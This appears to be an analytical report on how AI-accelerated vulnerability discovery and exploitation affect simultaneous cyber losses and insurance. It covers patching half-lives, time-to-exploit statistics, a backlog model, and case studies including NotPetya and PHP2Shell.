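Estimates of how many losses involve AI could be too high or too low. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer's view that most insurers are not set up to record AI's part in a loss, and that confirmed cases are only a small fraction of the real number, though Allianz sells cover for these risks. Investigators can usually tell which weakness an intruder used, but not whether a person or a model found it. Even when the flaw was an old one, the attacker may have needed AI to write the exploit.

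Many of the weaknesses that AI agents now find are not software flaws in the usual sense. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs. These might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find them in minutes. A forgotten key exposes only one organisation, so the rise since September has probably added mostly separate losses so far and made simultaneous ones only a little more likely. Recently patched flaws are more likely to cause simultaneous losses, because attackers know exactly where to look and many organisations remain open to the same exploit for days or weeks after the patch.

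## The race between exploits and patches

The harm a newly patched flaw can do depends on the exposed share, the fraction of systems that still lack the patch when a working exploit appears.

Suppose that half of the systems still unpatched on any day receive the patch within the next h days. Then h is the patching half-life, and the exposed share for an exploit that arrives t days after the patch is

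2^(−t/h)

| Exploit arrives | Half-life 30 days | Half-life 10 days | Half-life 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Day 5 | 89% | 71% | 31% |
| Day 1 | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| Before the patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, an exploit available on day 5 can reach 89% of systems, compared with 50% on day 30. Having it on day 1 raises that share only to 98%. Once exploits arrive within days, attackers gain little from writing them faster, while defenders can gain a lot from patching faster. If the number of unpatched systems halves every three days, 31% are still exposed on day 5.

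An exposed system becomes a victim only if attackers get to it before the patch does. If attackers reach a fraction a of the open systems each day, the share of all systems they eventually break into is

2^(−t/h) × a / (a + ln 2 / h)

For an exploit that arrives on day 5, this gives the following.

| Average time for attackers to reach an open system | Half-life 30 days | Half-life 10 days |
|---|---|---|
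| 100 days | 27% | 9% |
| 10 days | 72% | 42% |
| 1 day | 87% | 66% |

Even if exploits can hardly arrive any sooner, AI can still raise losses by helping attackers work through unpatched systems faster. Marsh and the NCSC both described that kind of change in the autumn. This also makes quicker patching less effective. Cutting the half-life of unpatched systems from 30 days to 10 spares two-thirds of the victims when attackers are slow, but only a quarter when they reach every system within a day or so.

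### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant publishes the best-known series on time to exploit, the average number of days between a patch's release and the first known attack. Attacks that come before the patch count as negative days.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The middle figures come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the 2018 and 2024 figures from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never exploit most flaws, so the last row does not mean that they reach a typical flaw a week before its patch. The average also blends zero-days, which pull it down, with n-days, which push it up.

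The average combines zero-days and n-days, so it can fall without anybody working faster. If attackers always used zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 30 days after it, the average would be −1 day when zero-days made up 62% of exploited flaws and −7 days when they made up 74%. These numbers are invented, but the share does change. In Mandiant's sample of 138 flaws from 2023, 97 were zero-days, or 70%, up from about 62% in the two years before. Some of that increase may come from companies getting better at detecting zero-days (CPO Magazine, *Mandiant*). The number of exploited zero-days has not grown steadily. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google's threat-intelligence group, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

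A few extreme cases can distort the average time to exploit, as they do the size of losses. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, Mandiant excluded 15 outliers from the 2023 average, which would have been 47 days with them and was five without. The 15 would then have averaged more than a year each. That is hard to reconcile with CPO Magazine's report that only two n-days took longer than six months, unless the calculation counted the time some zero-days were exploited before a patch as positive numbers. The figures for n-days alone are easier to interpret. Attackers used 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

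VulnCheck instead measures the time from a flaw's public CVE entry to the first evidence of attack. It counts every flaw for which that evidence appeared in the period, however old the flaw. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 such flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time fell to 80 days, from 120 days in 2025.

| First evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
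|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 4 years after | 209 (24%) | 93 (19%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The pace of attacks in the first month after publication almost doubled, from 80 in a year to 75 in half a year, while attacks on or before publication day became slightly less common. With the illustrative 30-day half-life, the table implies an average exposed share at first attack of about 37% in 2025 and 36% in early 2026. This assumes that patches come out on the publication date and that attacks are spread evenly within each band. The exposed share barely moved even though the median fell by a third, because fewer zero-days offset the faster n-days.

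The median would also fall if attackers simply had more new flaws to choose from. CVE entries grew 45% from one half-year to the next, while newly exploited flaws grew only 10%. A third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs websites, and most of those were in WordPress plug-ins. So the sample represents small websites better than the SAP and SharePoint servers involved in the costliest intrusions.

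Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports the most dramatic fall in average time to exploit, from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. Much of that drop is probably an artefact. If the years refer to when flaws became public, which seems likely, a late first attack has had more than five years to turn up for a flaw from 2020, but at most a year or so for one from 2025. Even if attackers never changed and were equally likely to start using a flaw on any day after its disclosure, the average time to exploit measured at the end of 2025 would be about 1,000 days for flaws from 2020 and about 120 for flaws from 2025.

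Catalogues differ even in what they count as an exploited flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps an official list, which federal agencies must act on. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, against 82 on CISA's list, and VulnCheck's count for the same months was six times CISA's. Flashpoint finds that n-days make up over 80% of exploited flaws, while Mandiant found 30% for 2023. Mandiant looked only at flaws disclosed that year, whereas Flashpoint's catalogue covers four years and so can include flaws that attackers first exploited long after disclosure.

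CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports that Rapid7's average time to exploit fell from 61.0 days in 2024 to 28.5 in 2025, while the median time before a vulnerability was added to CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Every series shows faster exploitation, though none measures the speed-up cleanly. Most of the fall came before AI could write difficult exploits. Mandiant's average had already dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, and Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI was the direct cause of breaches.

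### How fast organisations patch

Antonio Nappa and colleagues came close to measuring the exposed share directly in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015). They used five years of data from 8.4 million computers to track patches for 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, such as browsers and document readers. In the median case, at least 86% of vulnerable computers were still unpatched when an exploit came out. Programs that updated themselves did better. The figure is probably too high for browsers today, because software makers have since made automatic updates much more common. The study covers PCs rather than company servers.

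The usual tool for measuring how fast companies patch is a survival curve, which shows the fraction of flaws still open after each number of days. In 2019 the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, a company that helped clients rank flaws for repair, published such curves in their *Prioritization to Prediction* series. Companies took about a month to close a quarter of their flaws, about 100 days to close half, and over a year to close three-quarters. With a constant half-life of 100 days, they would have closed a quarter in 42 days and three-quarters in 200. Real patching is faster at first and slower later, so a single half-life underestimates how many systems stay open for a long time.

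Those curves include thousands of flaws that nobody ever attacked, and companies reasonably leave many of them unfixed. Companies fix flaws on CISA's list faster. Bitsight, which rates companies' security by scanning their systems from the internet, found in a 2024 study of more than a million organisations that the median listed flaw took 174 days to fix and the median unlisted one took 621. Its scans cover only internet-facing systems, and the sample includes many small organisations with no security staff.

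The newest data cover large companies better, and show them fixing a smaller share of their flaws and taking longer to do it. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws they had in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 50% more listed flaws to fix. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, supplied the underlying records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and that 9% had no prospect of a fix soon.

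Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. This differs from the 43-day median because it covers only closed cases, which leaves out the slow ones that are still open. A full fix also requires dealing with every affected machine, so one forgotten laptop is enough to delay it. If each of 100 machines independently has a 99% chance of getting the patch in time, the chance that all 100 get it is only 37%.

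The date from which patching time is counted matters just as much. Qualys counts from the day CISA lists a flaw, often well after the patch. Verizon's 2024 edition counted from the patch's release and found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of their listed flaws, while the first scans for such flaws appeared after a median of five days. On those figures, close to 90% or more of the flaws are still unpatched when the first scans appear. Qualys's customers also pay for scanning, so they know about their flaws and probably care more than most about fixing them.

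A constant half-life of 30 days is therefore a reasonable approximation for well-run companies patching the flaws attackers exploit most, but it is optimistic for everyone else.

### The systems that stay open

If the number of unpatched systems halved every 30 days, only about one in 5,000 would still be unpatched after a year. In the Qualys data, the share instead levels off at 9%, or about 47 million open cases. WannaCry spread in May 2017, about two months after Microsoft's patch, and NotPetya followed in June. Both relied on systems that were slow to be patched.

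Attackers exploit old flaws as well as new ones. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 55 flaws that had been public for more than four years, a count that excludes repeat attacks on the same flaws. Duo, a maker of login-security tools, reports Mandiant's observation that attackers keep using many flaws long after patches come out.

Abandoned software and unsupported devices stay vulnerable because nobody makes patches for them. The flaws VulnCheck listed as newly exploited in 2026 include some in network equipment from low-cost makers such as TOTOLINK, Tenda and D-Link. CISA also issued a directive this year on network devices that their makers no longer support.

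Operators of industrial systems have few chances to install patches. A refinery or power plant may stop only for scheduled maintenance, and the supplier may have to recertify the equipment after an update. If a plant shuts down once a year and patches come out at random times, it waits six months on average to install one. Among many such plants, 92% would still be unpatched 30 days after a patch came out. Operators usually defend the controllers by keeping them off the internet and away from the office network, so that an attacker needs another way in first.

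Firewalls, VPN gateways and similar network equipment have to face the internet to work, and much of this equipment cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders. Mandiant describes spies using malware called BRICKSTORM on such devices, where it survived reboots and standard clean-ups and stayed for nearly 400 days. Patching a device fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder. The exposed share understates the damage from a zero-day, because some systems counted as patched on day 30 have already been broken into.

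### Why patching takes so long

Carelessness explains some delays in patching, but a company that installs every patch on the day it appears risks breaking its own systems. Brown (2026), in *Schrödinger's Vulnerabilities*, lists the difficulties a security chief faces: testing, updates that may break something else, scheduled downtime, and old systems that nobody can patch. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It was a routine update of threat data, not a patch, but it showed the danger of installing an update everywhere at once.

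*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), by Steve Beattie and colleagues, showed that waiting to install a patch can be sensible. The chance that a patch is defective falls as other users discover its problems, while the chance of an attack rises with time, so the best time to install is when the two risks balance. For the patches they studied, that was around 10 or 30 days after release. Of the n-days that attackers exploit, 29% are now exploited within a week, which shifts the balance towards earlier installation, but there is still a reason to wait. VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws in early 2026 were equal to only 1.4% of the new CVEs, so a company that rushed every patch would risk bad updates mostly to fix flaws that no attacker would have used.

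Companies also have to know what they own before they can patch it. Flashpoint claims that most large organisations would be lucky to have an accurate inventory of even a quarter of their assets, though it sells help with that problem and gives no source for the figure. Components inside other products are even harder to track. Nappa and colleagues studied 80 flaws in code shared by two programs and found that the programs' patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days. A user who updated one program could believe the flaw was gone while the other program still had it.

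In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive for federal civilian agencies that sorts flaws by four tests: whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and whether the system faces the public. CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four, an agency has three days to fix it and must check whether intruders have already got in. Flaws that meet fewer tests can wait, some of them until the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a CISA official, told AFCEA, an association for government technology staff, that advances in AI make this kind of prioritisation particularly important now.

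A three-day rule would prevent most attacks other than zero-days, which it would only shorten. In VulnCheck's figures for early 2026, 61% of newly exploited flaws had their first known attack more than a month after publication. But CISA's most urgent category includes flaws that attackers are already using, so the three days often start after attacks have begun.

### What AI does for each side

Turning a patch into an exploit means comparing the software before and after the change and working out what the change prevents. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues automated parts of this process for five Microsoft programs, and the automated steps often took minutes. Language models have since made the process cheaper and much more general. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 87% of them, compared with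 7% without the descriptions. In 2025, a system called CVE-Genie reproduced about half of 841 published flaws, with working exploits, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

These results explain why n-days should become easier to exploit. Most of what an attacker needs to build an exploit is a description of the flaw, and every disclosure supplies one. The results don't show how quickly criminals would benefit. Tenable, another scanning company, found that when somebody publishes a working exploit, the median delay after the CVE entry is three days, though the average is 21. Attackers therefore often had a free exploit in the first week without any AI. By the exposed-share formula, an AI that cut the delay from three days to one would raise the exposed share from 93% to 98%. The bigger change would come from AI writing working exploits for the many flaws that nobody used to bother exploiting.

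The 2026 data so far give only weak signs that easier exploit-writing is speeding up attacks. In VulnCheck's data, the pace of attacks on n-days within a month of publication almost doubled, as easier exploit-writing would predict. But when attacks on or before publication day are included, the pace rose only about 14%, from 336 in all of 2025 to 191 in the first half of 2026. Some of the shift may come from flaws receiving their CVE entries a little earlier, so that attacks that would have come on or before publication day now come after it. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find and confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. The data end in June, before the rise in incidents that Reuters and Marsh reported for October.

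AI can already write fixes for many software flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average. Customers of Claude Security already use AI to find and patch flaws outside contests.

Writing a patch faster does not shorten patch latency, however, because latency starts when the patch comes out. AI that writes patches helps the software's maker release a fix sooner after finding a flaw. A hospital or factory that uses the software still has to test and install each patch, and it now has more of them. The hospital would benefit from AI that tests updates on a copy of its systems, installs them in stages and undoes them if something breaks. Abbasi argues that only automation of this kind can close the gap. Qualys sells such automation,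 but its own figures show that organisations can close many more cases without it. They closed about 59% more within 28 days in 2025 than in 2024, although the number of cases grew by 78%.

The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes bug bounty programmes, including curl's, shutting down because reports came in faster than anyone could handle them.

### When findings outrun repairs

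Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, turns this queue into a mathematical model of one organisation's network. Each system has a pool of U undiscovered flaws, which new code refills and discovery drains. People find a fraction λ of the pool in each period, and AI multiplies that by k. Only a fraction θ of the finds need action, so the repair team receives

θ × k × λ × U

new jobs per period. The team can complete at most μ. If more than μ arrive, the backlog grows, and that happens once k passes the critical acceleration factor

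k* = μ / (θ × λ × U)

A hypothetical company has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, adds 10 a month and finds 1% of the undiscovered flaws each month. Half of the flaws it finds need action, so its team gets five jobs a month and could handle 20. The critical factor, the multiple of current discovery at which jobs would match the team's capacity, is therefore 4. AI then multiplies discovery by 8, twice the critical factor.

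| Month | New jobs a month | Backlog | Wait for a new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 27 | 77 | 3.8 months |
| 12 | 18 | 90 | 4.5 months |
| 18 | 13 | 64 | 3.2 months |
| 24 | 10 | 13 | 0.7 months |

A team with four times the capacity it needed is behind for two years. The backlog then clears because the pool of existing flaws has run out and new jobs are falling back toward five a month, half the number of flaws that new code adds. Faghani also distinguishes a temporary shock from a permanent overload. The overload is permanent only if flaws that need action enter the code faster than the team can fix them, or if better models keep making more flaws findable.

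When new repair jobs exceed what staff can sort through, they misjudge which are urgent, and dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. The backlog also lengthens repair time, and each flaw is exploitable for the repair time minus the time attackers need to build an exploit. If repair takes 43 days and building the exploit takes 20, the window is 23 days. If AI cuts the building time to five days, the window grows to 38 days, and if AI cuts it to one day, the window grows to 42. The window can never be longer than the repair time, which is another form of the exposed-share result.

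The last part covers spread. Systems in a company trust one another: they share administrators' passwords, or accept each other's connections. In the model, an intruder moves from one system to the next more easily if the connection is strong, if nothing separates the two, and if the second system has a long backlog of its own. Faghani proves that a break-in dies out if

κ × ρ < δ

where δ is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems, κ scales how strongly intrusions spread, and ρ measures how well connected the vulnerable systems are. It works like the reproduction number of a disease. If each intrusion leads to more than one further intrusion before defenders contain it, the attack grows by itself. A longer backlog raises ρ. With the paper's standard settings, a rise from one unfixed flaw per system to three almost doubles it. Segmentation, which means dividing a network so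 that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others, lowers it.

Faghani tested the model on simulated networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with k between 1 and 10. Backlog and damage grew with k, and damage was worse in networks with hubs or short paths than in random ones. He then compared defences on the network with hubs, with k set to 8, averaging 32 runs for each. He modelled faster repair as a doubling of the team's capacity, and segmentation as a 60% cut in the strength of connections.

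| Defence | Backlog per system | Share of network value lost | Largest compromised cluster | Steps until a fifth is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster repair | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 2.4 |

With no defence, the largest cluster was 0.84. The combination does best on value lost and cluster size, though only modestly better than faster repair alone, and it does no better on the other two measures. Faghani's abstract suggests that segmentation can beat faster repair in networks with hubs, but here faster repair does better on every measure. In every row, the network loses a fifth of its value within two or three of the 70 steps, so direct break-ins through the backlog probably outweigh any reduction in spread from segmentation. Weaker attacks might well give a different ranking.

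Nobody has calibrated the model to a real organisation. Faghani calls the simulation synthetic and varies the assumed link between backlog and spread, because most companies can't observe it. Halving connections and doubling staff also cost different amounts, so a company can't use the ranking alone to decide where to spend its money.

The assumption of a fixed repair capacity deserves the most doubt, because the critical factor depends on it. Cyentia and Kenna found that organisations of all sizes fixed roughly one in ten of their open flaws a month, so those with more flaws fixed more. If a team fixes a constant fraction f of its backlog each month, the backlog settles at the number of new jobs per month divided by f. That level rises in proportion to discovery, and there is no threshold beyond which the backlog grows without limit. The Qualys figures for 2025 fall between the two assumptions,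 as closures rose with the workload but not as much. A company in that position becomes gradually more exposed as AI finds more flaws.

Faghani's network also covers only one company. When a widely used product has a flaw, thousands of companies add the same patching job to their queues on the same day, and the number an attacker can reach at once depends on their patching half-lives.

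## How flaws in shared software produce simultaneous losses

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of suffering a loss in any year, and the losses are independent, 10 firms suffer one in an average year and 19 in a 1-in-200 year. Now suppose half of each firm's 1% comes from a single shared cause, such as a flaw in a product they all use. The shared cause has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and when it occurs, half the firms suffer a loss. Each firm's risk is still 1% and the average still 10 losses a year, but a 1-in-200 year now has about 500.

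| | Independent losses | Half the risk from one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average year | 10 losses | 10 losses |
| Typical (median) year | 10 | 5 |
| 1-in-200 year | 19 | about 500 |
| 1-in-200 year with 10,000 firms | about 127 | about 5,000 |
| If one firm has a loss, chance that a given other firm does too | 1% | about 25% |

An insurer normally makes its losses more predictable by adding customers. If losses are independent, growing from 1,000 firms to 10,000 cuts the loss in a 1-in-200 year from 1.9 times the average to about 1.3 times. If the losses come from a flaw in a shared product, the 1-in-200 loss stays at about 50 times the average, because the new customers use the same product.

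Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones. A ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no strike. An insurer relying on such a record would see about five losses a year, half the true average, and no sign that the firms' losses are linked.

The number of victims of a real flaw depends on how many firms use the product and how quickly they patch compared with how quickly attackers reach them. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 firms run one copy each, and an exploit arrives five days after the patch. If the number of unpatched copies halves every 10 days and attackers take 10 days on average to reach an unpatched copy, the formula in the previous section gives about 250 victims. With a 30-day half-life, it gives about 430.

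### NotPetya

In 2017 most companies that did business in Ukraine filed their taxes with M.E.Doc, an accounting program made by a small family firm in Kyiv. Hackers from Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, broke into the firm's update servers and hid a backdoor in the program. ESET, a Slovak security company, traced the earliest tampered update to 14 April. On 27 June the hackers used the backdoor to install NotPetya on M.E.Doc customers' machines.

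From there NotPetya spread through each company's network by itself. It used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built for a flaw in Windows file-sharing and kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit in April, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw. NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of each infected machine and used them to log in to others, including patched ones.

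The passwords explain why patching protected companies so poorly. The attack came 105 days after the patch, and if the number of unpatched machines had halved every 30 days, only about 9% would still have been open. But if each machine on a network of 50 has a 9% chance of being unpatched, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is. One was often enough, since its memory might hold an administrator's password. (Companies patch many machines at once, so the true chance was lower, but the largest victims had tens of thousands of machines.)

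The program looked like ransomware and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying was pointless because the identification code shown to victims was random and could not be used to unlock their files.

Andy Greenberg's 2018 *Wired* article and his book *Sandworm* (2019) describe how NotPetya spread through the whole of the shipping company Maersk from one computer, on which the IT department had installed M.E.Doc at the request of an executive in the Odessa office. Maersk handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping, and the attack stopped work at 17 of its 76 port terminals. The company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The only surviving copy of the data that controls logins to its network was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack.

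Greenberg also lists what the largest victims reported losing:

- Merck, the American drug maker: $870 million
- FedEx, through its European subsidiary TNT Express: $400 million
- Saint-Gobain, a French building-materials company: $384 million
- Maersk: $300 million
- Mondelez, the food company: $188 million
- Reckitt Benckiser, a maker of household goods: $129 million

These losses come to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the $10 billion usually quoted for NotPetya. The $10 billion is a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Greenberg. The government did not publish its calculation, but the figure looks plausible if it includes losses by the victims' customers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) estimated that those customers lost about four times as much profit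 as the infected companies. Applying that ratio to the $2.3 billion gives a total of about $11 billion, though some of the lost business must have gone to competitors.

Property Claim Services, which compiles loss estimates for insurers, put the insured loss at a little over $3 billion, most of it under ordinary property policies. Some insurers went to court to avoid paying. InsuranceERM's *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks* calls the $10 billion an "insurance impact", probably by mistake.

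These multinationals were not the targets, but they had an office or a supplier in Ukraine and few barriers between that office's network and the rest of the company. The damage then reached firms with no infected machines. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* gives the example of businesses waiting for goods stuck in ports run by a crippled shipping company.

### Six other large incidents

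The table compares NotPetya's closest relatives with other incidents that hurt many organisations at once.

| Incident | Cause | Number hit | Economic loss | Insured loss | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Self-spreading ransomware using EternalBlue, two months after the patch | Over 200,000 machines in about 150 countries | Up to about $4 billion | $50–60 million | A researcher triggered an off switch in the code the same day |
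| Log4Shell, December 2021 | New flaw in Log4j, a free component of countless programs | Unknown, out of hundreds of millions of devices with the flaw | No reliable total | No reliable total | Attackers had to adapt the exploit to each program |
| MOVEit, May 2023 | Zero-day in file-transfer software | About 2,770 organisations | No reliable total | No reliable total | The thieves copied data and left systems running |
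| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Stolen login at a company that processes US medical payments | Most US hospitals, and data on about 190 million people | $2.87 billion for its owner, UnitedHealth | Little, as UnitedHealth insured itself | Rival processors, and emergency loans to hospitals and doctors |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty software update | About 8.5 million machines | $5.4 billion at the largest US companies | $0.4–1.5 billion | Nobody meant harm, and the company withdrew the update in 78 minutes |
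| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | Break-in at one carmaker, by a route that is not public | Over 5,000 organisations | £1.9 billion | None reported for the carmaker | Production restarted after about five weeks |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The figure for WannaCry's insured loss comes from Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, and the estimate of its economic loss comes from Cyence, which models cyber risk. CyberCube, a risk-analytics firm, made the early estimate of insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage. That estimate equals roughly 3% to 10% of global annual cyber insurance premiums, according to Day's (2024) *Preliminary insured losses from outage between $400mn-$1.5bn*.

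The MOVEit thefts almost certainly cost far less than $15.8 billion, the figure reached by multiplying the nearly 96 million people whose data the thieves took by IBM's average cost of $165 per stolen record. IBM's average came from breaches of about 100,000 records or fewer, and each extra record in a larger breach costs less.

AI that finds new flaws faster would not have made most of the events in the table more likely, because only Log4Shell and MOVEit clearly began with a newly found flaw. NotPetya and WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Change Healthcare's attackers logged in with a stolen password to a system that did not require multi-factor authentication, and CrowdStrike's outage involved no attacker. Log4Shell had the widest reach of any flaw in the table, but the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that attackers had exploited it less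 than many experts expected.

Widespread AI searching might even have prevented two of these events. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. At RAND's estimated rate of rediscovery, the flaw had a 75% chance of staying secret that long. If AI searching had raised the rate to, say, 50% a year, the chance would have been only 3%. Microsoft would probably have patched the flaw years earlier, and most machines would have had the patch by 2017.

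### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, is the best test so far of how AI discovery affects shared software. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody yet knew how to attack it. Every proposed repair risked breaking existing software or slowing PHP down, and work on a fix stalled for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

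On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP using AI. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take control of a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Two weeks later, Wiz reported further ways to exploit it. The speed of these finds supports the idea that searchers with similar AI tools will find the same flaws, though all three teams were looking closely at PHP at the time. Anthropic's Mythos had scanned PHP earlier in the year, months before anyone reported a working attack.

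The foundation gave the largest web hosts their fixes early and planned to publish the patch on 22 October. Word leaked on 20 October, and the foundation released the patch the next day, 71 days after the reports from Calif and OpenAI. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attack attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks those attackers either stole details of the flaws or found the flaws independently.

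Some organisations chose downtime over the risk of a break-in. Operators took Wikipedia and some European government websites offline, according to Sellers (2026), in *NSA warns of critical website flaw*, and banks in Japan also went offline. A shared flaw can therefore cause losses at many firms on the same day even if no attack succeeds.

Attack attempts soon reached the millions, but few succeeded. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October. The next day, dozens of experts gave the same account in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) and argued that most public exploit code worked only in ideal lab conditions.

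SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, a Dutch research lab had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to exploit. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had withdrawn its claim that PHP2Shell was behind an attack on a European government agency.

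The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the best-documented real break-ins. Researchers at the Israeli security firm Dream found that a suspected China-linked attacker had taken over 25 firewalls from one large vendor on 25 October, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker appeared to have used AI to write much of the code. About 19,000 of these firewalls were visible on the internet, but the attacker narrowed the list to 240 by country and software version and succeeded on about a tenth of them.

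These firewalls ran PHP 8.0, an old version that the October patch did not cover. Many owners may not have known that their firewalls ran PHP. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) reports CyberCube's warning that many products contain PHP code that customers cannot fix themselves.

Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, thinks the same variety also protects PHP users. Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, reports Henriques's argument that crashing a server is easy but taking control of one can take weeks or months, and that attackers must repeat the work for each combination of version and settings. Security companies had made a similar argument about Log4Shell.

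The variety also slows repair. Only about a third of the PHP installations that the ratings firm Bitsight could identify used versions covered by the official fixes, though some Linux distributors write their own fixes for older versions. Even current versions needed further fixes after the official one. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP had patched seven more critical flaws and had to correct an incomplete PHP2Shell fix. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route.

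Insurance claims had not arrived in large numbers by early November. Henriques expects them to lag the break-ins by weeks, because a company usually files a claim only after it receives a ransom note or has data stolen. Coalition benefits if customers stay worried, but claims do lag break-ins. Some losses may never be attributed to PHP2Shell, because the flaws can also leak passwords, and an attacker who uses a leaked password months later will look like any other intruder with a stolen login.

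Rating agencies and modellers mostly expect the PHP flaws to cause a long series of separate losses, although *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) quotes the rating agency AM Best calling them the kind of systemic scenario "that has long worried cyber insurers". CyberCube does not expect a single catastrophe, and Moody's thinks small businesses with little security staff may suffer individual break-ins for some time. Log4Shell followed this pattern. In February 2022, two months after its patch, Iranian government hackers used it to break into a US federal agency through an unpatched server.

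On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Few break-ins were confirmed partly because of that reaction, since the largest hosts had patched before most attackers knew where to look. Whittaker largely credits the early patches, but also thinks the industry was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

### What a catastrophe needs besides a flaw

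PHP2Shell had enormous reach but has so far caused little confirmed loss, while NotPetya started from one country's tax software and cost billions. CyberCube argues that a once-in-a-century event may be only "a few degrees of separation" from one that people remember. InsuranceERM lists three changes that would have made NotPetya far worse: a zero-day instead of a patched flaw, an intent to damage Western companies, and victims in a part of the US economy that buys more insurance. The last would have raised only the insured loss.

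Four conditions seem to matter most for the economic loss. The flaw has to reach many organisations, the attack has to spread without a person working on each victim, it has to disable systems rather than only copy data, and recovery has to be slow. The table adds Slammer, a program that spread through Microsoft database servers in January 2003.

| Incident | Wide reach | Spread by itself | Disabled systems | Slow recovery |
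|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | About 75,000 servers | Yes | No, but clogged networks | No |
| WannaCry | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some victims |
| NotPetya | Mainly firms with ties to Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
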